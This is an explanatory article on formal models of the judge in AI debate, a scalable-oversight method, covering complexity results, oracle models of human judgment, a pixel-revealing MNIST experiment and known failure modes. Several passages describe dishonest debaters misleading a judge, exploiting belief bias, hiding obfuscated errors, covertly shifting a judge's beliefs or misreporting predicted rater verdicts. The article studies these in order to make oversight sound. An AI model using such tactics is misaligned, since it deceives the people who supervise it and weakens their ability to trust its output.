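# Formal models of the judge in AI debate

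## What is AI debate, and what does its judge do?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person with limited time and knowledge, picks the winner. Both systems are trained on a zero-sum reward, so the winner gains what the loser loses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, and theorists have since tried to establish when the honest side wins. Every theorem on the subject models the judge as a precise mathematical object, ranging from a fast computer program to a source of random answers. A theorem's practical value depends on how closely that object resembles the actual judge.

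### Work that is too long or too hard to check

Developers train AI models partly by having people score outputs and pushing the model toward the kinds that score highly. This works for tasks that people can do themselves and for some that they can't. For example, Irving and colleagues point out that anyone can recognize a good backflip by a simulated robot, even though nobody could steer the robot through one by hand.

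Even experts would struggle to judge some AI output. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one, which would make the full output hard to judge. Expert review can also be too expensive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage of a contract matters, yet no developer can pay experts to read an entire contract for each training example. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and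 time.

Debate adds a second AI system with a reason to look for flaws in what the first one says. A person who would never have found an error may still recognize it once the second system points it out. The alleged error may not be real, so the first system gets to reply, and the exchange continues.

### The game, and one short debate

In the rules that Irving and colleagues set out, both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the debate and names a winner. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. If both could earn a reward for seeming honest, they might settle on a shared lie. The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement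 of the proposal, compares the arrangement to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. (Machine learning researchers also use "debate" for groups of models that discuss a problem and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates that technique from debate before a judge, which is the only kind at issue here.)

In the standard example, two debaters are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge hadn't considered, and the judge now leans toward Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she concedes. The debate narrows the judge's task from weighing many considerations about two destinations to judging one claim about passport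 processing, which anyone can look up.

Only the judge's opinion at the end of the debate counts. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would have picked Bali without knowing about the passport, and after one more statement would have picked Alaska without knowing about the fast service. The debate runs until one side sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind.

Alice and Bob also leave out most of the subject, including beaches, prices and jet lag. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of the proposal, represents the possible arguments about the vacation as a branching tree and a single debate as one path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if the debaters choose their arguments well. Alice raised the passport because she expected it to be her strongest argument, so its failure suggests that her others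 would have failed too. The same logic explains the rule that Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, since Bob only had to beat the answer she gave.

Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that, in debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

### The vocabulary of the theorems

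To prove anything about the game, theorists borrow from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The question under debate becomes a *decision problem*: a yes-or-no question about an input $x$, such as whether a given number is prime. Papers write $L$ for the set of all inputs whose correct answer is yes, and call this set a *language*, so $x \in L$ just means that the right answer for $x$ is yes. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps on an input of length $n$ stays below some fixed power of $n$, up to a constant factor. Complexity theorists use this as a rough boundary for feasible computation. Three classes of problem come up constantly:

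- P contains the decision problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.
- NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.
- PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it runs for an exponentially long time.

A polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in P on its own, and any problem in NP with one AI system supplying evidence. Irving and colleagues proved that with two perfect debaters, it can decide any problem in PSPACE.

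Nobody knows how to write human judgment as a program, so many debate papers model it as an *oracle*, a black box $\mathcal{O}$ that takes a question and returns an answer in one step. An algorithm can use the answers but cannot see how the oracle produces them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, define a debate as two debaters $A$ and $B$ (they say "provers") together with a *verifier* $V$, the algorithm that applies the rules and outputs the winner. $A$ argues for yes and $B$ for no. They exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds. $V$ then examines the messages, may put questions to $\mathcal{O}$, and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The protocol decides $L$ if it meets two conditions, for some numbers $c > \tfrac{1}{2} > s$:

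- *Completeness*: if $x \in L$, the honest $A$ gets the output 1 with probability at least $c$, whatever strategy the opponent uses.
- *Soundness*: if $x \notin L$, no strategy in $A$'s seat gets the output 1 against the honest $B$ with probability above $s$.

The exact values of $c$ and $s$ matter little, because repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens any constant gap between them.

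The order of the wording matters more. Both conditions fix the honest strategy first and then let the opponent vary, and the opponent may have unlimited computing time. This is a demanding requirement. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every throw loses to some other throw, but no throw beats all the others. Some debate protocols have only a weaker guarantee. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced a protocol in which every dishonest strategy for Alice has a good reply by Bob, but the reply depends on Alice's strategy and works on average over a range of questions instead of on each one. Li and colleagues recover the stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. They prefer it because they expect training to be more stable when honesty is the best strategy regardless of what the opponent does.

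In either version, the existence of a winning honest strategy is one thing and a training process that finds it is another.

### Three jobs under one name

In the vacation debate, one judge enforced the rule against switching to Hawaii, settled the fact about passports, and decided who had won. Formal papers divide this work into separate roles, and they do not all use "judge" for the same role.

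Applying the rules, which is the verifier's job, can be almost mechanical. Two strong programs can debate who is winning a game of Go by playing it out, and a novice who can count the final score can judge the result. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, distinguish rules that simple code can enforce from rules that require judgment. A program can forbid a debater to repeat a sentence, but someone has to decide whether a new sentence merely rephrases an old one. A program can also end the debate after a set number of rounds, but it takes judgment to tell when the debaters have nothing relevant left to say.

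Supplying human judgment on a *leaf* is a different task. A leaf is a subclaim at the end of a chain of decompositions, simple enough to put to the judge directly. The prover-estimator paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives an example from code review. One system submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The dispute moves to a single call to a software library, then to the library's documentation, and finally to which version of the library the production environment uses. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code. In the formal version of debate, this person answers one question, and the verifier computes the payoffs from the answer.

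A judge can also read the whole exchange, form an overall view, and pick a side. The original rules describe this kind of judging, and experiments with human judges usually test it. Kovařík and Carey model it mathematically. Their judge starts with probabilities for the different ways the world might be and updates them on each fact the debaters reveal. It then rewards each debater according to how close that debater's answer is to the judge's final estimate, compared with the opponent's answer.

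Descriptions of debate can easily switch between different accounts of the judge's job. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes human judges reading "the debate, or some output from it", and adds shortly afterwards that judges typically rule only on the final subproblem. Reading a whole debate and ruling on its last subproblem require different abilities, so evidence that people are good at one is weak evidence about the other.

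The division also determines what can count as a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that formal analyses such as the 2023 paper treat the human's answers as defining what is correct. Under that treatment, a person ruling on a leaf cannot be wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead study a person who questions a single AI system and acts as the verifier. This person checks claims against an independently fixed truth, and sometimes checks them badly.

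A model can replace the human judge. Irving and colleagues expected that models trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates, because human time is expensive. This substitution may not be harmless. The purpose of debate is to help the judge reach correct judgments, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that the two kinds of judge differ in this respect in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

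### Five questions about any model of the judge

The models in the literature differ in their answers to five questions.

1. *What can the judge compute?* Irving and colleagues allow any polynomial-time algorithm. The 2023 paper aims for a verifier whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of a question to the oracle. Kovařík and Carey's judge updates its beliefs perfectly, however hard the calculation.

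2. *How much does it read?* The judge in the original game sees the entire debate. Irving and colleagues also consider one who can follow only a few consecutive statements at a time out of a hundred. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the individual bits of the transcript that the verifier has to inspect.

3. *How often does the protocol consult human judgment?* This is separate from the amount of reading, since a verifier can process a long transcript mechanically and put one question to a person. In the contract example, the aim is to show a human rater a fixed number of sentences, no matter how long the contract is.

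4. *What errors does it make?* The simplest models have none. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, represents the human as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers, which leaves room for two kinds of error. A judge who gets a question right 70 percent of the time, at random, becomes reliable after enough repetitions and a majority vote. A judge who misreads the question the same way every time does not, and the protocol has to find a different question to ask.

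5. *Can the debaters predict it?* Alice should raise the passport only if she expects the judge to find it decisive. The 2023 paper gives the debaters access to the same oracle as the verifier, on the grounds that trained models already know a good deal about how people judge. If debaters predict badly, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns, they will miss important arguments and the answers will get worse.

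### Why a guarantee may not carry over

A proof about debate can fail if one of the properties it assumes of the judge or the debaters changes. Irving and colleagues found such a case in their own paper. Suppose Alice states the result of a long simulation and its state at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains an error, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. If every step has exactly one correct outcome, a false final result implies a wrong step somewhere, and Bob can lead the judge to it. But if each step involves chance, Alice can choose the random outcome every time. She could claim that a thousand coin tosses all came up heads, which is extremely unlikely, and a judge who examines only one toss would have no grounds to object.

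Human errors do similar damage. The post on systematic errors describes a protocol that would be safe if the human made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with real humans. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may correct the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the biases of judges below it. The essay presents this as an intuition, and no theorem locates the threshold.

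A guarantee can fail even when the judge stays the same. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which an argument contains an error that neither debater can find. The prover-estimator paper illustrates it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that no range contains one. Bob can quickly test the number and learn that she is wrong, but to win he has to pick a range that contains a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The judge would rule correctly on any leaf, but Bob cannot lead the debate to a false one. The original theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would not have this problem.

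Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras formalized their main theorem about randomly varying judgments in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, so the theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions. The proof doesn't show that a human rater behaves like the oracle in the theorem, which is a question for experiments. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" as a separate assumption in their sketch of the argument a developer might one day make that a debate-trained system is safe, meaning that human answers must reward correct claims reliably enough on the particular questions that reach the judge.

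## What can debate decide if the judge is a fast, error-free algorithm?

In the first formal model of debate, the judge is an error-free polynomial-time algorithm and both debaters have unlimited computing power. Debate can then settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger than the set of problems the judge could settle alone. Irving and colleagues offered this result as an analogy. They didn't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and they had doubts about people as judges.

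### How the number of messages sets the limit

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a deterministic algorithm $H$ that takes a statement, runs for a polynomial number of steps, and outputs one bit for true or false. With this judge, the problems debate can decide depend on how many messages the debaters may send before $H$ runs.

With no messages, $H$ must answer the question $q$ on its own. With one message, Alice can supply evidence. If the question is whether some route through fifty cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometers, she names a route and $H$ adds up the distances. With two messages, Bob can reply, so Alice needs a message that wins against every possible reply. In the vacation debate, two messages would be enough to find the best of any number of destinations if the judge could reliably compare any two, because Bob could counter any other choice by naming a better one.

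The table uses $\exists$ for "there is" and $\forall$ for "for every". The last column gives the training method that Irving and colleagues compare with each case.

| Messages | The answer is yes if | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)=1$ | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | $\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$ | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$ | $\Sigma_2$P | two-round games |
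| a fixed number $n$ | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)=1$ | $\Sigma_n$P | $n$-round games |
| polynomial in the length of $q$ | the same, with a growing number of turns | PSPACE | games of variable length |

The classes with a fixed number of messages form the *polynomial hierarchy*. Fortnow's *Beyond NP* (2005) traces it to work in the early 1970s on whether a given logical formula is the shortest one with its meaning. As a debate, this question takes two messages. Bob proposes a shorter formula that he says is equivalent, Alice names an input on which the two formulas differ, and $H$ evaluates both formulas on that input.

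### A debate with three moves

The standard PSPACE problem is to decide whether a *quantified formula* is true. Here is a small one, in which each variable is either true or false:

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\exists z:\quad (x \lor y)\;\land\;(y \lor z)\;\land\;(\lnot y \lor \lnot z)$$

The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not". The formula means that there is a value of $x$ such that, whatever $y$ is, some value of $z$ makes all three brackets true. Alice defends this claim and chooses values for the variables marked $\exists$. Bob attacks it and chooses a value for the variable marked $\forall$. They choose in the order the variables appear.

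1. Alice sets $x$ to true. If she chose false, Bob would set $y$ to false and break the first bracket.
2. Bob can no longer break the first bracket, so he tries to cause trouble in the other two. He sets $y$ to false.
3. Alice sets $z$ to true, which the second bracket now requires. The third bracket holds because $y$ is false. If Bob had set $y$ to true, she would have set $z$ to false.

$H$ substitutes the three values, finds every bracket true, and declares Alice the winner.

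Now suppose Alice has to choose $z$ before Bob chooses $y$, so the formula begins $\exists x\,\exists z\,\forall y$. The brackets are the same and $H$ does the same work, but Bob wins by giving $y$ the same value as $z$. The third bracket fails if both are true, and the second fails if both are false.

In either version $H$ checks only one of the eight possible combinations of values, which isn't enough to establish that the formula is true. If Bob mistakenly chose the opposite of $z$ in the second version, $H$ would declare Alice the winner even though her claim is false. The verdict is reliable only if both players choose their best moves. With 100 variables there would be $2^{100}$ combinations and $H$ would still check only one, so the debaters do nearly all the work of finding the answer.

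### Why many messages reach PSPACE and no further

A computer with a polynomial amount of memory can work out who wins any such debate. It explores the tree of possible debates one branch at a time and reuses the same memory for each branch, though this can take exponential time. Debates of polynomial length therefore can't decide anything outside PSPACE.

The other direction uses the halving trick from the simulation example. The complete state of a computer with memory of size $S$ can take at most $c^S$ values, for some constant $c$, so if the computer ever reaches "yes", it does so within $c^S$ steps. Alice claims that it does, and the debaters halve the run until a single step is left for $H$ to check. The number of halvings is proportional to $S$, because each one cuts an exponentially long run in two. For each halving, Alice writes down a snapshot of the computer's state, which has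 length about $S$, so the debate has length proportional to $S^2$.

Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting primes. There are six primes from 1 to 16. Suppose Alice claims seven, and splits them into four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then has to split her three, and says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the two, and she assigns one to 13 to 14 and one to 15 to 16. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to say that 15 or 16 is prime. $H$ only has to check her sums and test whether one number is prime. For numbers of up to $n$ bits, the debate needs about $n$ halvings, while the fastest exact algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps.

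However, Alice must compute the correct counts to play honestly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) object that the honest debater in this model may have to simulate exponentially many steps, which no real AI system could do.

### Referees before AI debate

The mathematics is much older than the proposal to train AI systems by debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied machines that can branch into several next steps. At some points the machine accepts if at least one branch leads to acceptance, and at others only if all of them do. They proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Each branch ends in an accepting or rejecting state, so their model has no separate judge. Fortnow describes the same machine as a game in which two players take turns writing bits and a fixed polynomial-time judge names the winner. That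 judge applies its rule without error and can read everything the players wrote.

Several changes to this game leave its power the same. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys versions in which the second player only tosses coins. The game still decides exactly PSPACE, even if the referee has to accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. So when the judge is an ordinary algorithm, a skilled opponent adds no power beyond what random challenges provide. Brown-Cohen et al. (2023) explain that competition does add power when the judge consults an oracle.

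Complexity theorists were also using the word "debate" by 1995. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine a busy voter with time to hear only a few random snippets of a debate between two candidates. They prove that, with a suitable debate format, those snippets are enough to identify the winner with high probability.

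Feige and Kilian (1997) studied a game between two competing provers in which the referee runs in polynomial time, may err with a small probability, and hides each prover's messages from the other. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) summarizes this model. If each prover answers one message, in parallel, the game decides PSPACE. With polynomially many turns, it decides EXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. The power of debate therefore depends on what the judge lets each debater see, as well as on the judge's speed. In Irving and colleagues' game, both debaters see everything.

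Canetti, Riva and Rothblum later brought competing provers closer to practice with *refereed delegation*. A client with a weak computer asks several servers to run the same program, and gets the correct result if at least one server is honest. When the servers disagree, the client can narrow the dispute to one step and carry out that step itself. As referee, the client has to execute a step of a known program correctly, but doesn't have to interpret an argument.

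### A judge that sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment with a judge whose rule was fixed but often wrong. Only the debaters saw the image, a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from either four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels (those on the pen stroke).

In each game, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel at a time, up to the limit. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake any. In the main version, both players named their digits in advance, and the judge picked whichever of the two its network scored higher. In a harder version, the liar didn't name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

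A search program, rather than trained players, chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations and running the judge on the results. In the version with commitment, the program played nine games per image, one for each false digit, and the honest side got credit only if it won all nine.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, with commitment |
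|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The version without commitment is the closest match to the test on random pixels, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both. Debate helped in this version too, but the gain depended on who moved first. With four pixels, an honest player who went first won 51.0 percent of the time, barely better than the result with random pixels. Making the liar commit added 25.5 percentage points with four pixels, more than twice the gain from debate without commitment. With six pixels, both gains were roughly 15 points. The benefit of commitment fits the rule against switching from Alaska to Hawaii, since a liar who can change the story gives the honest side many more lies to refute.

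Debate also changed the judge's mistakes. On random pixels they were spread fairly widely over the digits, whereas successful lies in debate clustered on 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this, because players could reveal only pixels on the digit's strokes. An honest player therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

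Like $H$, this judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, and the players can consult it as often as they like. A human judge can be wrong, as this network can, but debaters can't test 10,000 continuations on a person before each move. Debaters who can only reveal pixels also can't flatter the judge or mislead it through clever wording. The experiment is good evidence that debate can help a weak, fixed judge decide facts that nobody can fake, but much weaker evidence about arguments in ordinary language.

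Irving and colleagues built a website where people play both debaters and the judge. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and talk to a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice might say that a small rectangle is centered on the cat's green eye. If Bob says the green spot is a blade of grass, she can reply that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The honest player usually won in informal games, but the researchers left formal tests for later.

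### What changes when a person replaces the algorithm

The PSPACE theorem shows that for every problem in the class, some judge $H$ makes debate work, and the proof constructs that $H$ to fit the problem. Nobody can construct a human judge this way. If a person replaces $H$, perfect debaters still reach a definite result, but that result depends on the person's verdicts at the ends of all the possible debates and is not necessarily correct.

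A few wrong verdicts can be enough to make the wrong debater win. In the three-move example, suppose that $H$ wrongly rejects one combination, with $x$ true, $y$ false and $z$ true, and is right about the other seven. Its accuracy is 87.5 percent, yet Bob now wins every well-played debate, even though the formula is true. He sets $y$ to false, and Alice's only good reply leads to the combination that $H$ gets wrong. The debaters choose which case the judge sees, so accuracy on randomly chosen cases is a poor guide to accuracy in a debate. Their choices can also help the judge. The pixel judge did better in debate than on random pixels because the honest player also helped choose the pixels.

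Irving and colleagues were particularly concerned with *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Possible remedies include a majority vote among several judges, more weight for those who judge well, and training. It might also be enough to know which questions people can't judge reliably. Good debaters would probably learn to influence the bias, which would help only if it is easier to reduce than to amplify.

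Unlike an error-free algorithm, a person may also fail to apply the rules of the game. In this kind of debate, refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. The judge should rule for Alice, but may still find Bob's other point convincing.

Perfect play also requires the debaters to know how the judge decides. Alice could plan her moves in the formula game because she knew that $H$ would require all three brackets to be true. If the rule were hidden and she couldn't test it, she couldn't work out which moves win, even with unlimited computing power. This problem can arise with AI judges as well as human ones. In their 2026 paper on how much a verifier has to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the verifier is a large language model or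 another opaque system, whose structure the debaters can't exploit.

The model also assumes that the judge takes in the whole debate, which can be very long even with a polynomial limit on its length. If the limit is the cube of the question's length, a 1,000-character question allows a debate of a billion characters, too many for a person to read, though an algorithm can process them. The theorem still holds for a judge who can follow only a few consecutive statements at a time, if each statement has polynomial length. But Irving and colleagues suspect that people judging this way would make more mistakes.

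The judge may also have to rule on a subject it doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is in a certain lemma, and the debate narrows to whether one unfamiliar statement follows from three others. A person could in principle check the logic without knowing the terms. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical without the opponent noticing.

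Reading a debate affects only the verdict $H$ gives, but it can also change a person's beliefs about other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that debaters who lead the judge to the correct verdict can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them, and in what order. In their mathematical example, a debater shifts its probability estimates by amounts too small to lose the debate. These shifts convey information about an unrelated hypothesis, and the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A guarantee that the verdict is correct doesn't limit this influence.

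Finally, the theorem assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as is true of a quantified formula. But the answers to many questions that people would want to ask AI systems depend on how someone weighs several kinds of evidence. A debate follows one line of argument at a time. Irving and colleagues note that this works well when the considerations add up, as the counts of primes do, but they aren't sure that it works in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) make the related point that the most efficient methods in the wider theory of interactive proofs need a mathematically precise task, such as one for which the verifier has the code that checks a solution. Developers who train a model to follow human intentions usually have no such code.

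## Why is human judgment modeled as an oracle?

Irving and colleagues fitted their judge to each problem, which nobody can do with a person. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore split the judge into a set of instructions that anyone can read and a black box, or oracle, that represents human judgment and that the instructions can call. Debate still works with the black box added, but some well-known methods for checking the work of a single powerful computer fail.

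### Instructions with questions for people

A task in the 2023 model consists of instructions $M$, which may be in ordinary language, and the oracle $\mathcal{O}$, here a function whose only answers are yes and no. When $M$ reaches a point that calls for judgment, it puts a question $z$ to the oracle and continues with the answer $\mathcal{O}(z)$. The correct result for an input $x$ is whatever $M$ outputs when it runs with these answers:

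$$x \in L \iff M^{\mathcal{O}}(x) = 1$$

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The input is the existing literature, and the instructions are to search it, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgment, unlike checking how long a trial lasted, so $M$ puts that question to the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ for each study. The oracle can also stand for search results, sensor readings or anything else $M$ can consult but not inspect.

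If $M$ runs for $T$ steps, it can query the human oracle up to $T$ times. Debate is meant to create the same incentives as if people answered every query, with a small fraction of the work. So in this model, debate can save human effort, but its judgments can't be better than those of people patient enough to answer every query.

The model also covers tasks in which the AI system must find the method. The researcher might ask only whether caffeine helps, and Alice would then write a plan and justify each step. $M$ becomes a general instruction to check that every step is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such tasks arguably the most important ones for safety. They say a key limitation is that the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could check, given enough time.

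Brown-Cohen and Irving doubt that any computation lies entirely beyond this limit. Human judgment is a computation, and so is what the AI system does. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the system's computation should have a version in steps small enough for a person to follow. But that version may be too long to use. For example, a model might apply a quick rule learned from its training data, while the justification a person could follow is as long as the data itself.

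### Who answers when someone queries the oracle

The verifier and both debaters can query $\mathcal{O}$. In practice, a human rater answers the verifier's queries, while a debater model predicts what a rater would say, using what it learned in pretraining and earlier debates. Only the verifier's queries therefore count as human labor.

In a debate involving 400 caffeine studies, Alice writes down a predicted human judgment for each study. Bob makes his own predictions and names one of Alice's that he thinks is wrong, and the verifier asks a rater about that study. The rater answers only one query, and this would still be true with 40,000 studies. But each debate may need its own query, so 100,000 training debates would still need up to 100,000 human answers.

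Debaters who can predict the raters don't have to report their predictions honestly. Alice may know that raters would reject a study and still write that they would accept it. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let debaters predict the raters without assuming that the debaters are honest, and require real people to answer the verifier's queries. This is meant to ensure that actual people would agree with the trained model's decisions, which a simulation of people can't establish.

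Human raters answer questions only during training. Two models, Alice and Bob, debate each other, and the raters' answers help determine which one earns the reward. In deployment, the models still debate, but nobody consults a rater. The user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

This second stage needs an assumption that the theorems don't supply. The theorems describe a debate in which the verifier can send a disputed step to $\mathcal{O}$. In use, the verifier can't do this, and safety depends on whether Bob still objects to real errors, and only to those, on questions unlike the ones in training. For this kind of reason, Buhl and colleagues' safety argument includes online training, which continues after deployment. Even then, they claim it works well enough only where the stakes are low.

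### Proof methods that look inside the judge

A theorem *relativizes* if it remains true when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle. Shamir's theorem that IP = PSPACE, the best-known result about checking a single untrusted computer, does not relativize. IP is the class of problems for which one all-powerful *prover* can convince a polynomial-time verifier of a true answer by exchanging messages with it, but can rarely convince it of a false one. Because IP = PSPACE, an opponent adds no power when the judge is an ordinary algorithm.

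The proof turns logic into arithmetic. As a small example, suppose a prover claims that three of the four ways to set $x$ and $y$ make "$x$ or $y$" true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace the formula with the polynomial $p(x,y) = x + y - xy$, which has the value 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The polynomial also has values at other numbers, and the verifier makes use of them:

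1. The prover sends $s(x) = x + 1$ and claims that it equals $p(x,0) + p(x,1)$. The verifier checks that $s(0) + s(1) = 3$.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes $s(5) = 6$.
3. The prover sends $5 - 4y$ and claims that it equals $p(5,y)$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and gets $5 - 28 = -23$. It then works out $p(5,7)$ for itself and also gets $-23$.

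A prover who claimed four instead of three would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so they almost certainly differ at a random number. The error then remains in the next step, and the verifier finds it by the final step. With $n$ variables, the same method checks a claim about $2^n$ combinations in about $n$ rounds.

The final step fails when the formula contains an oracle. Suppose the formula includes a rater's opinion of a study, and $x$ determines whether the rater sees study 0 or study 1. The rater can judge either one, but there is no study 5, so the opinion is undefined at $x = 5$. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), argues that this reliance on algebra is why IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize. As support, he shows that the theorem does hold for algebraically extended oracles.

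*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proves that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every random oracle, so no proof can extend the theorem IP = PSPACE to every oracle. The paper's test problem is whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the $2^n$ possible questions of length $n$. Changing any one answer changes the result. For $n = 20$ there are about a million questions, so a verifier that asks 1,000 of them will usually miss any given one. For most oracles, then, some answer could change with little chance that the verifier asks for it, and the messages that convinced the verifier before the change would usually still convince it afterwards, even though the correct result is now different.

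Two debaters can settle the same problem by counting the yes answers in the way they counted primes. After 20 halvings, one question is left, and the verifier puts it to the oracle. This procedure doesn't depend on how the oracle produces its answers. The formula game also works if the final check includes an oracle query, so the original PSPACE theorem for debate relativizes, as Chen, Kalai and Xi note in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

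The *PCP theorem* fails with oracles too. It shows that a prover can write a proof for any problem in NP with enough redundancy that a verifier has a fixed chance of catching an error by reading three randomly chosen bits of it. Fortnow constructed an oracle for which this is false even if the verifier reads $n^k$ bits. The problem is to decide whether the oracle answers yes to at least one question of length $n^{2k}$. The obvious proof is such a question, but $n^k$ bits are too few to identify one question among $2^{n^{2k}}$.

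According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the theorems don't establish it. A random oracle's answers are unrelated to each other, whereas a rater's opinion of one study helps predict their opinion of similar ones. Fortnow even argues against drawing any conclusions from random oracles. The result of Chang and colleagues illustrates his point, since one prover is enough for PSPACE in the ordinary setting, but for almost every random oracle it isn't. It does follow that a method with only one prover must exploit some structure, either in human judgment or in the task.

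### One bad clause in a thousand

Brown-Cohen and Irving recall how Robert Moses, who held no elected office, drafted laws for New York State in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them didn't realize how much. Suppose an AI system drafts a law with $N = 1{,}000$ clauses, and the law is acceptable only if a rater would approve every clause:

$$M^{\mathcal{O}}(x) = \mathcal{O}(z_1) \land \mathcal{O}(z_2) \land \cdots \land \mathcal{O}(z_N)$$

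Suppose also that approval of some clauses gives the verifier no information about the others. A rater would reject exactly one clause, but the prover claims that all are fine. If the verifier checks 10 clauses at random, it has a 1 percent chance of finding the bad one. It has to check 667 for a two-thirds chance, and all 1,000 to be certain. Questioning the prover doesn't help, because the prover can answer every question as an honest prover would if the bad clause were acceptable. The verifier can't detect the difference until it asks a rater about that clause.

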